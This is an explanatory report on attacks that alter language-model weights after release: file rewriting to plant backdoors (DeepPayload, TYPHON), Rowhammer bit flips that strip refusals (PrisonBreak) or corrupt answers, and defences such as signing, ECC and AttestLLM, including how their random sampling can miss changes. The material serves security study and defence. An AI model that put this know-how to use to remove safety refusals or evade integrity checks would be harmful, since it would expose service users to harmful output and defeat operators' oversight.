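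These benefits apply only to requests that stay on the device. Apple Intelligence handles most tasks locally but sends more complex ones to Apple's Private Cloud Compute servers, according to SecurityWeek. heise reports that the system decides when to use the servers and that the switch is seamless. A user may therefore not know whether the device or a server processed a particular message.

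## Changing a model's weights after release: replaced files and bit flips

An attacker can change the weights of a sound model after its release, either in the stored file or in the copy loaded into memory to run the model. Changing the file requires write access or a way to make the victim install a different one. Changing the copy in memory may require neither, because on some memory chips a program can corrupt another program's data by rapidly reading its own data.

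### Rewriting the stored file

*DeepPayload* (2021) showed that an attacker could add a backdoor to a finished model without training it. Phone apps usually carry models in a compiled form that can be run but not trained. The attacker takes such a file apart into its calculation steps, adds a branch and puts the file back together. The branch contains a small detector that checks the input for a trigger. The model gives the attacker's chosen answer if the trigger is present and its normal answer otherwise.

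In tests on five models, with samples from 30 users, the trigger worked 93.5% of the time. The extra branch reduced accuracy by at most 1.4% and added less than 2 ms of delay. The attacker needs the compiled file but no training data, and the file is often easy to copy out of an app. The attacker then has to get the altered model onto the victim's phone, for example inside a repackaged copy of the app. The branch changes the model's structure, so a developer can find it by comparing the file with the original.

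TYPHON, a more recent attack that Huang and colleagues describe in their survey, changes a model's weights but not its structure. The software that runs models on phones treats those models as read-only, so TYPHON rebuilds the model in a form that allows changes. It then calculates new values for selected weights and writes them in, without any training. The altered model can perform badly or contain a backdoor, while still working normally on harmless inputs. The survey gives no success rates for the attack.

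TYPHON's attacker needs the model file and, like DeepPayload's attacker, a way to get the altered version onto the victim's device. The hard part is finding which weights to change, because phone models don't provide the gradients that developers normally use to measure how much each weight affects the result. A language model has billions of weights to search, and Huang and colleagues mention no test of either attack on a model of this kind.

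### How Rowhammer changes data in memory

A computer's working memory stores each bit as an electric charge in a cell, and the cells are arranged in rows. The charge leaks away, so the hardware refreshes every row many times a second. To read any cell, the chip has to open the whole row, which slightly disturbs the rows next to it. In a Rowhammer attack, a program opens one row so often between two refreshes that a cell in a neighbouring row can lose enough charge to change its bit.

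The attacker has to run a program on the same machine as the victim, but doesn't need permission to read or write the victim's data. That data has to be stored in a cell weak enough to flip, beside a row the attacker can open. Attackers usually look for weak cells in their own part of the memory first, then manipulate how the system allocates memory so that the victim's data is stored in those cells.

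Newer memory chips have been easier to disturb. *GPUHammer* (Lin, Qu and Saileshwar, 2025) cites measurements in which the number of row openings needed to flip a bit fell from 139,000 in DDR3 memory to 10,000 in DDR4 and 4,800 in LPDDR4, a low-power type common in phones. Manufacturers responded with chips that detect heavily used rows and refresh their neighbours early, but researchers have found access patterns that get around this protection.

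### Why one bit can matter

Many language models store each weight as a 16-bit floating-point number. One bit gives the sign, five give the exponent e and ten give the fraction m. For ordinary values, the weight is

±2^(e − 15) × (1 + m/1024)

0.5 is 2^(−1), so its exponent bits hold 14, or 01110 in binary. Flipping the first exponent bit gives 11110, or 30, and the weight becomes 2^15 = 32,768. Flipping the last fraction bit instead would change 0.5 to about 0.5005, which would hardly matter. An attacker who can flip only a few bits therefore looks for small weights whose first exponent bit is 0.

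Storing weights as whole numbers limits the damage a bit flip can do. An 8-bit weight can take only 256 values, and flipping its top bit moves it by 128 steps, about half the range. Guo, Chakrabarti and Fan (2026) note in *TFL* that attacks on 8-bit models usually need more flips for this reason. Quantising a model to fit on a phone may therefore make it somewhat harder to attack this way, although it doesn't prevent the flips.

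### Flips on a real graphics card

GPUHammer was the first Rowhammer attack on a separate graphics card, the hardware that runs most large models. Lin and colleagues used an NVIDIA A6000, a workstation card that cloud companies also rent out. They timed reads to work out which addresses shared a section of memory, then ran many reads in parallel to open rows almost 500,000 times between refreshes. They hammered four sections and got eight bit flips.

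Flipping a single top exponent bit reduced the accuracy of five image-recognition models by 56% to 80%. The attacker had to share the graphics card with the victim, and error-correcting memory had to be off. The researchers tried to lower the models' accuracy, not to produce a particular wrong answer.

*PrisonBreak* (Coalson, Woo and colleagues, 2024) describes an attack that flips bits in a language model's weights to make it stop refusing harmful requests while otherwise working normally. A program tests candidate flips on an offline copy of the model, keeps the most useful one and searches again, because each flip changes which others will help. Finding 25 bits in a model with 7 billion weights took about nine days on one graphics card.

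In the main test, the researchers changed the bits in software and assumed that Rowhammer could do the same. Flipping 5 to 25 bits made ten open-weight models answer 80% to 98% of 159 harmful requests, up from an average of about 9%. The models' scores on ordinary tasks fell by only 2.3 percentage points on average.

In a later version of the study, the researchers flipped bits on a real A6000 graphics card. They found ten weak memory cells, but only two were useful. To change up to 25 weights with those two cells, they made the system repeatedly move the model out of the card's memory and back, so that a different weight landed on a weak cell each time. Five models then answered 69% to 91% of the harmful requests. This is the strongest evidence here that an attacker can deliberately change a language model's behaviour through hardware. However, the test assumed a shared card with particular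 memory software and no error correction.

The attacker also needs the model's weights, or those of a closely related model. Flipping bits chosen on an earlier training stage of Tulu 3 made the finished model answer 70.4% of the requests. When the bits were chosen on a model with the same architecture but different pretraining, the rate was only 19.5%.

Someone with the weights could remove the refusals from a private copy without Rowhammer. Bit flips therefore make more sense as an attack on someone else's service, whose other users would then get harmful answers. The change lasts until the operator fully reloads the model.

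### The other attacks on language models

Most other recent studies show which bits would do harm if an attacker could flip them. The studies differ in what the flips achieve and how much the attacker has to know.

Guo and colleagues' attack, TFL, makes a model give chosen wrong answers to selected questions while trying to leave its other answers unchanged. In their example, the model names William Henry Harrison as the first US president but answers unrelated questions correctly. The attack flips fewer than 50 bits. The attacker needs the full weights, and the study assumes that Rowhammer can make the flips.

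In *Invisible Hands*, Almalky, Wang and colleagues (2025) choose which bits to flip using a public model with the same architecture as the victim's, without the victim's weights or data. They tested the method on 8-bit and 4-bit versions of six models, assuming that the hardware flips would work. They aimed to make models fail or always choose one category, which is easier than removing refusals without other damage. This may explain why they needed less knowledge of the victim than PrisonBreak, where a shared architecture alone was of little help.

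In *Groundhog Bit-Flip Attack*, Lin, Zheng and colleagues (2026) attacked mixture-of-experts models, which divide part of the network into "experts" and use a router to pick a few for each token. Some experts are especially active when the model is about to stop writing. The researchers flipped three bits in the router for each of these experts, which made the router avoid them. The model then kept writing, and the customer paid for the extra text. On Mixtral, 111 flips made answers in a news-sorting test about 26 times as long, while accuracy fell only from 83.8% to 80.0%. On a DeepSeek model, the flips often made the output incoherent.

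They also tried this on a coding agent, but switched off the experts directly instead of flipping bits. The agent reached its step limit on all ten tasks, and its average plan grew from 519 to 1,459 tokens. The researchers say they did not carry out the full attack on hardware, and they assume that the attacker has the model's weights.

Yan, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Has the Two-Decade-Old Prophecy Come True?*, claim to have flipped one bit in the physical memory holding a language model with 1.5 billion weights. They report that the attack took 31.7 seconds and reduced the model's accuracy from 73.5% to 0%. The attacker needs a login on the victim's machine and must know which of the model's bits are sensitive.

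This claim needs independent confirmation. The paper reports up to about 464 accesses per second during the successful single-bit attacks. Ordinary memory refreshes each row at least every 64 ms, so that rate would allow only about 30 accesses between refreshes. Rowhammer requires thousands, according to measurements that GPUHammer cites. The paper may mean something else by "accesses", but as written, the figure doesn't fit the usual explanation of Rowhammer.

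| Attack | Result | Flips | Real or simulated | What the attacker had to know |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPUHammer | Image models lose most of their accuracy | 1 | Real, on a graphics card | The card's memory layout |
| PrisonBreak, main test | Models stop refusing | 5–25 | Simulated | The weights, or those of a close relative |
| PrisonBreak, hardware test | Models stop refusing | 19–25 | Real, on a graphics card | The weights and the card's weak cells |
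| Yan and colleagues | The model fails | 1 | Claimed as real | The sensitive bits and their place in memory |
| Invisible Hands | The model fails or favours one category | Few | Simulated | The architecture |
| TFL | Chosen questions get false answers | Under 50 | Simulated | The weights |
| Groundhog | Answers run on | 3 per expert | Simulated | The weights |

### Whether phones are a demonstrated target

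Phone memory is vulnerable to Rowhammer in principle. Lin and colleagues note in the GPUHammer paper that researchers have flipped bits in low-power memory, including through the graphics processor built into an Arm chip. Coalson and colleagues expect their attack to be easier on low-power memory than on their graphics card, because low-power memory has far more weak cells. But none of the studies in the table flipped a language model's bits on a phone.

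An attacker would first have to get a program onto the phone, probably inside an app. Getting the weights would be easier, since the attacker may be able to copy them from another phone. But weak cells differ between memory chips, so the program would have to find them on each victim's phone. For now, DeepPayload's altered files are the better-demonstrated threat to phone apps.

### What a signature can and cannot detect

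Model signing protects the stored file. The developer computes a hash of the file and signs it with a secret key. Before loading the model, the device computes the hash again and checks the signature with the developer's public key. Changing even one weight changes the hash, so this check would catch the altered files that DeepPayload and TYPHON produce.

The signature check works only if the attacker can't remove it or replace the public key. Someone who repackages a whole app can do both, so the phone also has to verify who published the app. A valid signature, like a matching hash, doesn't rule out a backdoor added during training.

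Checking a signature when a model is loaded also doesn't detect any later change to the weights in memory. If an attacker flips a bit in the loaded copy, the file on disk stays the same and would pass another check, even though the running model has a different weight.

Reloading the model from disk would remove the flip. But operating systems often keep copies of recently used files in memory to save time, and the Groundhog paper points out that an attacker could corrupt the model's copy instead, so a reload that used it would bring the damage back.

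### Checks while the model runs

The software could also periodically hash the weights in memory and compare the result with the original hash. This would detect any flip still present during the check, but repeatedly reading several gigabytes takes time, and the model could give bad answers between checks.

Coalson and colleagues tested defences that need less computation. One limited each layer's weights to their original range before every answer, which removed extreme values such as 32,768 and reduced the share of harmful requests answered from 87.2% to 9.6%. When the attacker knew about the limit and chose bit flips that stayed within it, the share rose to 70.2%. Another defence had the model consider the user's intention before answering. This reduced the share to 7.8%, but an attacker who planned for it raised it to 88.7%. Both defences make the attacker's search harder but don't repair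 the altered weights.

### Error-correcting memory

Error-correcting memory stores extra bits alongside the data so the hardware can detect and repair small errors. NVIDIA recommends it as the main defence against Rowhammer on its graphics cards. It would probably have stopped the isolated flips in GPUHammer and PrisonBreak, attacks that required it to be off. Some operators turn it off because it can use about 6% of the memory and slow the card by up to 10%.

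Error correction repairs only a limited number of errors in each piece of data, so an attacker who can cause enough flips at once may get past it. Researchers had already done so on ordinary DDR4 memory. *GPUThor* (2026) reports up to 23,500 times more flips on graphics cards than earlier attacks and concludes that error correction is not a secure defence there. Operators who share cards between customers should still turn it on, because it raises the number of flips an attacker needs, but they can't rely on it alone. Giving each customer a separate card would remove the access that GPUHammer and PrisonBreak depend on, but it would cost more.

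### AttestLLM

*AttestLLM* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to detect when a reseller has replaced the language model on a company's device with an unauthorised one. Before selling the device, the company slightly adjusts each layer of its model so that certain secret inputs produce a hidden signature. While the model runs, a program in a trusted execution environment regularly tests a few randomly chosen layers. If a signature is wrong, the device stops the model.

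AttestLLM's checks made replies 8% to 9% slower on average on a board with an Arm processor running Android. The researchers retrained four of a model's 32 layers to imitate tampering, and all four failed the checks. This is good evidence that AttestLLM can detect replaced layers, but the researchers didn't test it on bit flips.

Its random sampling is weaker against small changes. If a model has M layers, the attacker has altered t of them and each check tests k, the chance that r checks all miss the altered layers is

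P(missed) = [C(M − t, k) / C(M, k)]^r

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. Zhang and colleagues give the example of a 36-layer model with four altered layers. If each check tests four layers, ten checks all miss the change only 0.7% of the time. With one altered layer, a single check misses it with probability 32/36, and ten checks all miss it about 31% of the time. Even when a check does test the right layer, one flipped bit might leave the hidden signature intact.

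AttestLLM also has the system watch for changes to the memory that holds the model, which should catch a program that writes new weights there. Rowhammer changes a weight without writing to it, so the system would not report the change.
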